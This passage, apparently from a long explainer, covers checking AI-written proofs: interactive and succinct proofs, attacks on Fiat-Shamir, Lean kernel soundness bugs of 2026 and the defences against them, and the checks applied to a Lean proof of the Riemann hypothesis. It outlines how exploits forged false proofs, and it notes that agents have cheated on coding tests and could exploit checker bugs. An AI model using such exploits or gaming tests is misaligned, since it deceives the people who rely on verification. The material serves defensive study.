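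The theorem puts no limit on the prover's work, so a real AI may be unable to do it. In 2008, Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum found a more practical protocol, called GKR, for computations that can run as a fairly short series of parallel steps. The prover does only moderately more work than the computation itself takes, and the verifier does little more than read the input, so proofs of this kind are called doubly efficient.

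By the PCP theorem of 1992, anyone with a written proof in a formal system can rewrite it, with at most a polynomial increase in length, so that a verifier needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. The verifier always accepts a properly rewritten proof. If the statement has no proof of the permitted length, the verifier rejects any text at least half the time. As before, repeating the check reduces the soundness error.

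Spot checks on an ordinary proof are much weaker. If one line of Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem were false, a person who checked 1,000 random lines would have about one chance in 13,000 of finding it. The rewriting avoids this by spreading the effect of a mistake through the whole text. But it requires a complete formal proof, and anyone who has one will usually find it simpler to run the kernel. The AI must also commit to the text before the verifier picks the bits, because otherwise it could make up answers about a proof it hasn't written.

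### Proofs that a program ran

With cryptography, the prover can fix the text without sending it. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, and in practice nobody can find two inputs that give the same string. The prover sends a hash of the long proof, the verifier asks for random parts, and the prover reveals those parts along with evidence that they match the hash. Systems built on this and related ideas produce succinct proofs that a program gave a certain output, often short enough for a phone to check. Blockchains use these proofs to hand computations to outside servers that nobody has to trust.

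These proofs show that a particular program ran correctly, but not that the program does what it should. If a sorting program always returns the empty list, its owner can produce a valid proof that it returned the empty list. *VRMaaS* (2026) applies the technique to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A proof can show that a score came from the model the company promised to use, but the score may still be a bad one. The technique might be better suited to proof checkers, because a succinct proof that a kernel accepted a 13-million-line proof would save everyone else from repeating the check.

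To make such a proof, the prover turns the program's run into equations. Nethermind's *Towards formal verification of the first RISC-V zkVM* (2025) has a small example, a test of whether a number x is zero. The prover supplies an answer b, which should be 1 if x is zero and 0 if it isn't, and a helper number v. There are two conditions:

- If b is not 0, then x = 0.
- If b is not 1, then x × v = 1.

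If x is zero, no v satisfies x × v = 1, so b has to be 1. If x isn't zero, b has to be 0, and the prover sets v to 1/x. But if a programmer forgets the second condition, a dishonest prover can set b to 0 when x is zero and get a valid proof of a false result.

Proof assistants can exclude such mistakes. Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* reports Lean proofs that the equations for 62 processor instructions match the official specification of RISC-V, an open processor design. According to the company, the proofs assume that the tool used to extract the equations is correct and that the underlying proving system is sound, and they do not show that memory behaves consistently.

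That last assumption is a large one. Most succinct proofs are what cryptographers call arguments. *VRMaaS* defines a proof as sound against every prover, and an argument as sound only against provers limited to polynomial time. An argument therefore protects against a strong AI only if the AI can't solve the mathematical problems that the cryptography relies on. Sum-check with a live verifier doesn't depend on this assumption, because it is sound against every prover.

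### Attacks on the Fiat-Shamir transformation

In an interactive proof, the prover has to convince each verifier separately. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to avoid this in 1986. The prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result in place of the verifier's random choice. Anyone can check the finished record later.

However, the prover now knows each challenge in advance and can try again until it gets a favorable one. Twenty rounds of Freivalds' check, with a soundness error of about one in a million, are enough against a live verifier. But a prover that tried a million different wrong matrices in private would have about a 63% chance of getting one accepted, so proofs of this type need a far smaller error.

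A programmer can also leave something out of the hash. Sheoran and Wik, in *Unfaithful claims*, report six systems in which an attacker could prove impossible statements because the hash didn't always include the public claim. The same mistake in Freivalds' check would be to compute r from A and B but not C. The agent could then find out r before choosing C, and choose a wrong C that passes.

Even without such bugs, the known security proof for the general method assumes that the hash function behaves like a source of pure randomness. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this assumption can fail for a realistic system, whichever hash function it uses. Their attack on a version of the GKR protocol, described in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), uses a malicious program that receives its own hash as a secret input,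 works out which of its steps the verifier will inspect, and makes those steps look right. They could hide this program inside any other program without changing the other program's normal output. For example, a grading program would still grade all homework correctly, but a student with wrong answers could prove that it had marked them correct.

Polyhedra, a company that offered such a system, quickly released a patch that the researchers had suggested. A month later, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev published another defense. Both defenses require the program under test to be simpler than the hash function, so that it can't contain the code to compute the challenges. This limit isn't practical for every application, and Rothblum warned that there could be other attacks.

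Experts disagree about the danger. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but expects no practical break. Justin Thaler told Quanta Magazine that he worried more about bugs in implementations, and that concern seems fair given what Sheoran and Wik found. Ran Canetti considers the attack serious because someone might slip the malicious code unnoticed into a complex program. His worry seems more justified when AI agents write the program and nobody reads it.

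### The cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms but said the new US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography were unaffected.

Three days earlier, a US National Security Agency advisory had listed pairing-based cryptography among the methods that organizations should look for in their systems. Pairings are operations on elliptic curves, and many of the shortest succinct proofs depend on them. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's older guidance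 had already preferred the alternatives.

Then on December 6 the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers could attack the cryptography behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides who is sending money to whom. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the foundation urged users to withdraw their funds but considered the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets safe. *Ethereum Foundation* (Basis Desk, 2026), an AI-generated news item, says the weak component is BN254, a curve used for pairings.

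So the weaknesses probably do affect succinct proofs, although the companies haven't confirmed that their findings include BN254. Tornado Cash users withdraw money by proving that they made some earlier deposit, and anyone who can forge these proofs can take other people's deposits. The warning doesn't settle the disagreement between Valsorda and Hurst, because curves used for pairings have extra structure that attackers may be able to exploit. Succinct proofs that rely only on hash functions don't need such curves, but many systems convert their final proof into a shorter, pairing-based one, which attackers could forge if the curve is weak.

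### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum trained language models to act as provers in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025. The task was to compute greatest common divisors, and the proof was a pair of numbers like the −1 and 3 above. Their small model gave the right divisor almost every time. After training on examples of accepted proofs, it could also prove its answer for about 60% of inputs. This rose to more than 95% when the examples included the intermediate steps of the calculation.

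When the model can't prove a right answer, the user loses only that answer. The verifier still accepts no wrong answer from this model or any other, because its soundness doesn't depend on how the model was trained. The limitation is that someone has to design a verifier for each task, and one already existed for greatest common divisors.

Other researchers train the verifier too. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two models together, one to persuade and the other to judge correctly. The researchers hoped to find a protocol that would make the judge more reliable, even if the protocol wasn't mathematically sound. Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) continues this approach. Learned verifiers could handle questions for which nobody can write a checker, but a stronger prover may find arguments that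 fool them. Training a model to be checkable can also make it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) therefore leaves the problem-solving model unchanged and trains a second one to turn its solution into a checkable form with the same answer.

In debate, two AIs argue about an answer until a person has only a small step to judge, and each AI has a reason to expose the other's false claims. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent that does exponentially more. They assume that the debaters can write the argument out as steps that the person judges correctly. Where those judgments are uncertain, they also assume that small errors in them don't change the result much. A dishonest debater might still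 split a false claim into so many plausible steps that nobody can find the faulty one. In their follow-up, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one AI breaks the claim into steps and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true. They prove that an honest debater then needs only about as much computation as its opponent, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Neither theorem shows that training will produce debaters that play the honest strategy. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes doubly efficient interactive proofs instead, which need no second AI.

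## Errors in proof checkers and the defences against them

A proof checker is itself a program, and one bug in it can make every statement provable. Suppose a bug makes the checker accept both P and "not P". For any statement Q, P implies "P or Q", since only one of the two has to be true. "Not P" rules out P, so Q follows. Q could be Fermat's Last Theorem or the correctness of a bank's software. In Lean, a contradiction takes the form of a proof of False, a statement that should have no proof.

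An author could obtain a proof of False if the logic is inconsistent, if the kernel's code fails to enforce one of the logic's rules, or if the proof uses an extra axiom that is false. The faults found in Lean during 2026 were in its code, not its logic.

### Whether the logic is consistent

Logicians have proposed inconsistent systems before. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself exactly if it isn't. The mathematician Thomas Hales describes two remedies in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Ernst Zermelo's axioms for set theory don't allow such a set, and type theory makes it a syntax error to write one down. But Per Martin-Löf's first version of type theory, a forerunner of Lean's logic, had a type of all types, and in 1972 Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from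 it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against machine-generated mathematics, DeMillo and Lipton recall program verifiers of the 1980s whose axioms for set theory were inconsistent, or were false if an empty set existed.

Lean's logic has better support. As Mario Carneiro recounts in *Lean4Lean*, he proved that it is consistent if the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) remain consistent when combined with axioms for inaccessible cardinals. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations.

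This still leaves an assumption, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows why one has to remain. The theorem is that a consistent formal system containing a certain amount of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. For any system S with that much arithmetic, Gödel constructed a statement G that is true exactly when S contains no proof of G. If S proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists. That amounts to proving that G is false, and would make S inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside S, so S proves "if S is consistent, then G". If S also proved its own consistency, it would prove G and be inconsistent.

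A system's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that one. Logicians therefore prove the consistency of one system within a stronger one, and assume that the stronger one is consistent. Mathematicians have studied inaccessible cardinals for most of a century without finding a contradiction. This doesn't prove that there is none, but the consistency of these cardinals is probably the safest of the assumptions behind a Lean certificate.

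A consistent system can still prove false statements. If ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it remains consistent with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", even though that axiom is false. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) rules out a discrepancy of this kind between Lean and the set theory behind it by proving that the two systems have exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

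### Extra axioms and trust in the compiler

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) counts a statement as assured only if it has a proof in a consistent system fixed before the statement was chosen. Otherwise someone could add the desired theorem as an axiom. Lean permits this, and its kernel will accept any valid proof that uses the new axiom. *Palomar* (Tao, 2026), which announces a registry for Lean proofs, lists added axioms among the "cheats" that people have to look for.

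Added axioms are easy to find in a file that isn't written to deceive, because Lean has a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other results. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms: the axiom of choice, one that makes two statements equal if each implies the other, and one that allows equivalent objects to be treated as a single object. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation.

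*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, shows how an extra axiom can introduce a contradiction into Lean. Lean's proof command native_decide runs compiled code and adopts the result as an axiom. People use it because compiled code is much faster than the kernel at long calculations. While trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, the firm found that Lean had two conflicting versions of a function that extracts part of a text. For one byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition returned nothing, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The firm proved by ordinary evaluation that the extract was empty and by native_decide that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". Fermat's Last Theorem followed from this contradiction in a few lines.

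The editor displayed its usual check marks beside this proof, but the list of axioms had a fourth entry after the usual three, with native_decide in its name. A recipient who allowed only the three usual axioms would have rejected the proof. The kernel had correctly derived a false conclusion from a false axiom. Lean's developers fixed the memory fault behind the bug about three hours after the report, and the remaining mismatch within five days.

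The list is less reliable when the proof's author is dishonest, because the author's code runs inside the program that prints the list. DeMillo and Lipton mention attacks that hid false axioms from Lean's auditing commands.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. From 6, the sequence goes 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. By July 2026 nobody had proved or refuted the conjecture.

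On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready in an hour. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains what went wrong.

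Lean's users define types of data by listing the ways to build them. A tree, for example, might be a node with a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because it uses "list of trees" to define a tree, and the kernel handles it by generating an auxiliary type, in effect a list just for trees. Types can also have parameters, such as X in "list of X". A phantom parameter is one that plays no part in how the data is built. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped phantom parameters without checking the expressions the user had supplied for them. A user could supply an expression that broke the rules of Lean's logic and derive False from it. The fix makes the kernel check those expressions too.

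Ordinary Lean code couldn't have triggered the bug, because the part of Lean that translates it would have rejected the expression. But a Lean file can also contain programs that pass definitions directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did check phantom parameters. Its bug was that it failed to verify the name of a record's type in expressions that take one field out of the record. Kumar's disproof had such an expression in the place that Lean's kernel skipped, so the kernel never checked it, and the old version of nanoda checked it but accepted it. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug separately, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

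If two proof checkers have unrelated bugs, an honest mistake in a proof would almost never trigger both. But an author who knows about both bugs, or an agent that searches long enough, can build a single proof that exploits them together. Multiplying the checkers' small probabilities of failure, as one might for accidental errors, would therefore make the pair look far safer than it is.

According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used the bug "cheekily" when launching a company whose product relies on Candle, a proof checker he had helped write and prove correct. He wasn't trying to get a false theorem into the literature, and anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could find the cheat.

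### The bug hunt of summer 2026

Lean's developers fixed another kernel bug three days before Kumar's announcement. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a release note from the nonprofit that develops Lean, credits Patrick Hulin with finding the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Code running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug to prove False. The note treats this as no new danger because such code already had more direct ways to do so.

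After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on August 10, lists twelve changes from this period. Five fixed definite soundness faults, including the two from July, and most of the others were precautions. Two of the five faults, including the one behind the Collatz disproof, could also make the official kernel accept an invalid proof when it was run on its own to recheck an exported copy.

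De Moura published a second postmortem on August 24. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from September, removes three more ways to prove False. Selsam reported all three, using OpenAI's internal models.

One error was in the kernel's test of whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test sometimes fails on expressions that are equal, and the kernel grouped together expressions it had found equal. After confirming that A equals B and B equals C, it treated A and C as equal, even if a direct test of A and C would have failed. Whether the kernel accepted a proof could therefore depend on which tests it had run earlier. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this error.

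Another bug let someone extract data from a proof. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. For example, the statement that there is a whole number below 2 can be proved by giving either 0 or 1, and Lean treats the two proofs as equal. If a program could extract the number from a proof, it would follow that 0 = 1. Lean's kernel has a check to prevent this, but when the kernel couldn't determine whether an expression was a proof, it treated the expression as if it weren't one and skipped the check.

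The remaining fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while the kernel runs. The runtime counts how many places still use each object, so it can reuse the memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had only 32 bits, so an attacker could make it overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of available memory. The runtime would then free memory that the kernel was still using, and the attacker could use this to produce a proof of False. The same release also rejects old versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in them could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

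Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs. Paulson, who created Isabelle, acknowledges some in Isabelle and attributes several in Rocq to how its kernel handles pattern matching in recursive functions. He recommends HOL Light and HOL4, which have very small kernels, to people who care most about soundness.

Lean's history also suggests that added features contributed to the problem. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. Lean 4 was a rewrite, and the old external checkers no longer worked with it. *Lean4Lean* warned that the earlier soundness proof also no longer applied directly, because Lean 4 treated nested types differently. The Collatz bug turned up in the code for nested types two years later.

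All of these exploits needed deliberately constructed input, so they posed little risk to a mathematician writing an ordinary proof. The danger comes from an author who wants a false proof accepted, and it's unclear how often an AI agent will be one. De Moura warns in his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that "Reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut." Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in December in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts made to look as if one had.

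Breitner's observation is only partly reassuring. Agents have cheated on coding tests without being asked, when this took only a line of code that recognized the test. Breaking a kernel is much harder, and an agent that can't find a proof usually has easier ways to mislead people, such as weakening the statement. But at least some models can write kernel exploits when instructed to, as OpenAI's agent did.

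### The value of a second checker

Lean's developers have long advised people to run important proofs through independent checkers. On July 30 Paulson objected that he knew of no case in which such a checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared proof objects to a spare car, and in the Collatz case this backup had failed too.

Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all of the further mistakes that Selsam had found by then. This is evidence against Paulson's view but doesn't strictly refute it, because Selsam's AI found the faults in Lean's kernel and nanoda then rejected the proofs that exploited them. Nanoda didn't alert anybody to an error that they had missed. But it would have stopped an attacker who used those faults and knew of none in nanoda, which is the purpose of a second checker.

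The results were more mixed for the faults fixed in September. Nanoda rejected both exploits of the equality test but accepted the false proof that extracted data from a proof. The runtime fault didn't affect checkers that run without Lean's runtime.

DeMillo and Lipton say that independent checkers missed the Collatz error because of "shared architectural blind spots". This is wrong for nanoda, because the two bugs were unrelated. The explanation does fit the September fault, which neither program caught, and lean4lean, Carneiro's checker written in Lean. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its code for defining types was ported from the official kernel. Checkers in different programming languages can therefore share a mistake when one author follows another's design.

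Having more checkers still helps, particularly if they are written from the rules of the logic instead of from existing code. An attacker has to fool every checker the recipient runs, and may not know which ones those are. The Lean FRO runs a public "arena" for checkers, which had 36 entries in December.

### Rechecking a proof in isolation

A second checker doesn't help if the proof's author can tamper with the first one's report or with the files that both read. This is a practical concern in Lean, because checking a Lean file means running its author's programs, which can change the kernel's memory or write compiled files directly. De Moura considers proposals to restrict what such programs can do misguided. An attacker can always bypass the software that prepares the kernel's input, so the kernel has to run in its own process and reject bad input without help.

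The standard defense is to run the author's code once in an isolated sandbox, export the proof as plain data, and have a kernel check that data in a separate process. Lean's comparator tool also protects the statement being proved. The recipient writes a challenge, a Lean file with gaps for the author to fill. In de Moura's example, the author must supply a number named "large", such as 38, and prove that 37 < large. Comparator confirms that the author has not changed the recipient's statements and has used only permitted axioms, and it runs the kernel to check the proof.

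None of this protects against a fault in the kernel's rules. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that the Collatz bug worked even against comparator, and advises anyone dealing with malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda as well. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes "lake check", a Lean command available since October that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with the official kernel. With the option "--paranoid", the command also runs nanoda, lean4lean, two newer kernels called con-leche and con-ron, and a variant of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, whereas the usual version might give a wrong answer without warning.

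### Kernels that come with their own proofs

Breitner thought the real remedy was a checker proven never to accept a false statement. On July 30, he began a less ambitious first attempt with Claude, modifying nanoda to justify each step in a simpler logic based on set theory. As with a certifying algorithm, the justification covers only the proof being checked. The modified checker could handle a sizable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but the bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it.

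A surviving by-product is a tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated data types from a handful of basic ones and proves that the rebuilt versions follow the same rules. Paulson had argued for building types this way. The tool also caught both exploits of the faulty equality test.

Claude then wrote a kernel called con-leche in Lean and proved it consistent, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof uses Carneiro's translation of Lean's logic into set theory, which turns every type into a set and every expression of that type into a member of the set. In Lean, a proof of a statement is an expression whose type is the statement. The translation turns the statement False into the empty set. Claude proved that the translation works for everything con-leche accepts, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False, because that proof would have to be a member of the empty set.

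By Gödel's second theorem, Lean can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Con-leche's proof therefore assumes that the set theory used in the translation is consistent. The official Lean kernel, whose bugs prompted the project, checked the proof. This is circular, but a kernel bug would matter here only if the proof happened to exploit it, and other checkers can check the same proof. However, an AI wrote the proof and could in principle have exploited such a bug, so the supervision matters.

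Con-leche's safety does not make it slower than the official kernel. De Moura reports that it executes about 30% fewer instructions than that kernel on Mathlib, and checks the library's 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds on eight threads. When a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, con-leche was one of the first tools people used to check it.

This speed also helps answer DeMillo and Lipton's warning about a "Single Point of Collapse", where one unnoticed flaw in a shared library could support an ever larger body of false mathematics. That could happen while a flaw remains unknown. But once someone has fixed a kernel bug, people can run the corrected kernel over the whole library instead of rereading it, and any proof that depended on the bug will fail.

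Lean4lean may soon become another verified kernel. In August its consistency proof didn't yet cover the part of the logic where the Collatz bug was, and de Moura thinks finishing the proof would have exposed the bug. He expects the proof to be finished within months. Because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely, its proof would also be evidence about the design that most Lean users rely on.

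### Thompson's compiler attack

Con-leche's proof is about its source code, but computers run the machine code that a compiler produces from it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading the source isn't enough. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that always works. The login program's source looks normal, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the change.
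2. The attacker makes a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it adds both changes to the copy.
3. The attacker compiles this version, installs it, and restores the compiler's original source.

All the source code is now clean, but people have to compile it with the installed compiler, which puts both changes back each time. A compromised compiler could likewise produce a proof checker that accepts one particular false theorem, even though the checker's source is flawless and comes with a valid proof.

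Breitner made con-ron to guard against accidental compiler bugs, which are more likely than a deliberate attack like Thompson's. He used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. Lean's compiler and runtime are unlikely to have the same bug as Rust's, so checking a proof with both kernels protects against a bug in either language's compiler or runtime. An attacker using Thompson's method would have to compromise both compilers.

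In his 2009 dissertation, David A. Wheeler proposed a way to test a compiler for Thompson's attack. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler does not contain the attack, and compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the final machine code should match the suspect compiler's bit for bit.

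DeMillo and Lipton use Thompson's lecture to argue that checking a proof by computer only hides an endless chain of trust. They say a reader of an AI-written proof has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system and even the language model's reasoning. If the kernel is sound, the reader doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning. DeMillo and Lipton are right about the other three, and right to object to the promise of "absolute correctness" on Lean's home page. But the chain isn't endless, and people can shorten it. Candle, which Paulson calls "the ultimate" for soundness, is a version of HOL Light whose correctness proof extends to the machine code, so its users don't have to trust a compiler.

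People who rely on Candle still have to trust the processor and HOL4, the proof assistant that checked Candle's correctness proof. Thompson warned that an attacker could hide malicious code in a processor's microcode, its lowest layer of instructions, where it would be almost impossible to detect. Someone worried about this can repeat the check on a processor from a different manufacturer.

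## What has to be checked in a very long AI-written mathematical proof

In November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared as 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, people who knew Lean well were confident it was correct, although nobody had read more than a small part of it. A sound kernel can confirm that every step of such a proof is valid, but anyone relying on the result also needs to know which theorem the proof establishes.

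Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published a checklist on his blog, Xena. OpenAI had recently released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Some people took the code as a guarantee that those papers were right. Others pointed to that summer's kernel bugs and thought it meant very little. Buzzard thought it depended on four questions:

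1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

### How each check can fail

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n.

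This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code still compiles. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes the statement.

That slip is fairly harmless, because a sound kernel would reject every attempted proof and somebody would soon work out why. A slip that makes the statement easier to prove is much worse. Suppose the author had added the condition a = b. The equation would become 2a^n = c^n, which has no solutions because c/a would have to be the nth root of 2, which is irrational. The kernel would accept a proof of a few lines, and a careless reader might think it had confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem.

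Mistakes of this kind happen when an AI writes the statements as well as the proofs. In spring 2026, researchers at Meta announced that they had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who looked at the results. One of them, Jack McCarthy, examined a book for which Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Meta had relied mostly on other AIs to check whether the translations were faithful.

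Compiling the code is a more mundane hurdle, but until somebody does it, the code is only text that resembles a proof. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at Claude's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, he tried to compile them in a sandbox, but his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he saw it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

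A project can also compile without proving its advertised theorem. An older checklist from the Lean community, *Did you prove it?*, includes checking that the build covers the file with the main theorem. If it doesn't, the project can compile without errors even if that file is full of gaps. A dishonest author might instead change a definition or notation so that a familiar-looking statement means something else. The comparator tool guards against this by also comparing every definition the statement depends on.

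The remaining question, whether the proof is valid, is a matter for the list of axioms and the kernels.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. When the real part of s is greater than 1, this function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...,

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would mean that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be.

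Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He released no paper with the proof because, he explained, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). People could therefore check only the Lean code, which consisted of 175,187 modules (files).

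The statement was the easy part, because Alpöge didn't write it. It comes from the Mathlib library and amounts to this:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The mistake with Fermat's Last Theorem is a reason to check the case where n is 0. The formula then gives −2, which is the first zero to exclude, so this case is correct. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. The mathematical zeta function has no value at 1, so Mathlib uses a placeholder, and the condition keeps the placeholder from affecting the hypothesis.

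A reader also has to trust that Mathlib's ζ is the Riemann zeta function. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they developed this part of the library and used it to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. That is a good test, because a badly wrong definition would probably have made known theorems unprovable. They also published the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before anyone had a proof, so they could not have written the statement to fit one.

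Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all the modules without errors on the day of the announcement. He recorded his results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). To check that the release did not include a doctored Mathlib, he compared 8,322 of the library's compiled files with the official ones, and they matched byte for byte. He also confirmed that Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

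Sutherland then exported the proof, which took up about 62 gigabytes, and checked it with several kernels. Con-leche, the kernel that comes with its own consistency proof, accepted the whole export in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Nanoda took 28 minutes. Anyone who has the export doesn't need to compile anything, so a computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory is enough to repeat the check.

Some kernels could not check the whole proof at first. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest Lean returned no verdict because they didn't support one kind of data definition that the proof used. Lean4lean, which Sutherland ran on the compiled files, could not finish checking five modules until he raised its step limit. Neither result was evidence against the proof, since a sound checker may fail to accept valid proofs.

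When Sutherland last updated his page that evening, the official kernel was still working through the export and comparator hadn't finished. The following day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The communities gave their grounds under Buzzard's four headings:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement.
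- Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export.
- Volunteers had put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
- The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers had accepted the export.

These are strong grounds, although Claude's involvement in almost everything could be a worry. Claude wrote the proof with Alpöge and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland used Claude to run his checks. If those had been the only checks, a suspicious reader could reasonably have asked for more. But Claude wrote neither nanoda nor the official kernel, and many people compiled the code on their own machines. Sutherland also published the files and commands, so a skeptic can repeat his checks without using an AI.

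The certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's release also proves four other theorems, including the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, a large family of functions related to the zeta function. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the release, shows that those four are stated in one of Alpöge's own files, not in Mathlib, so somebody had to read the statements more carefully. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, prints all five statements as they appear in Lean and explains why they have the intended meaning. He ran the checks himself at the University of Waterloo and found no errors either.

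A much shorter proof appeared on November 25, in lsernau's *grh-lean*. It has 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length, and Rubinstein confirmed it too. At two seconds per line, someone could look at every line in just over five working days, compared with more than three years for the first version. Large reductions seem to be common with AI-written proofs. Hales mentions a formalization of sphere packing in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

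### Statements that are hard to check

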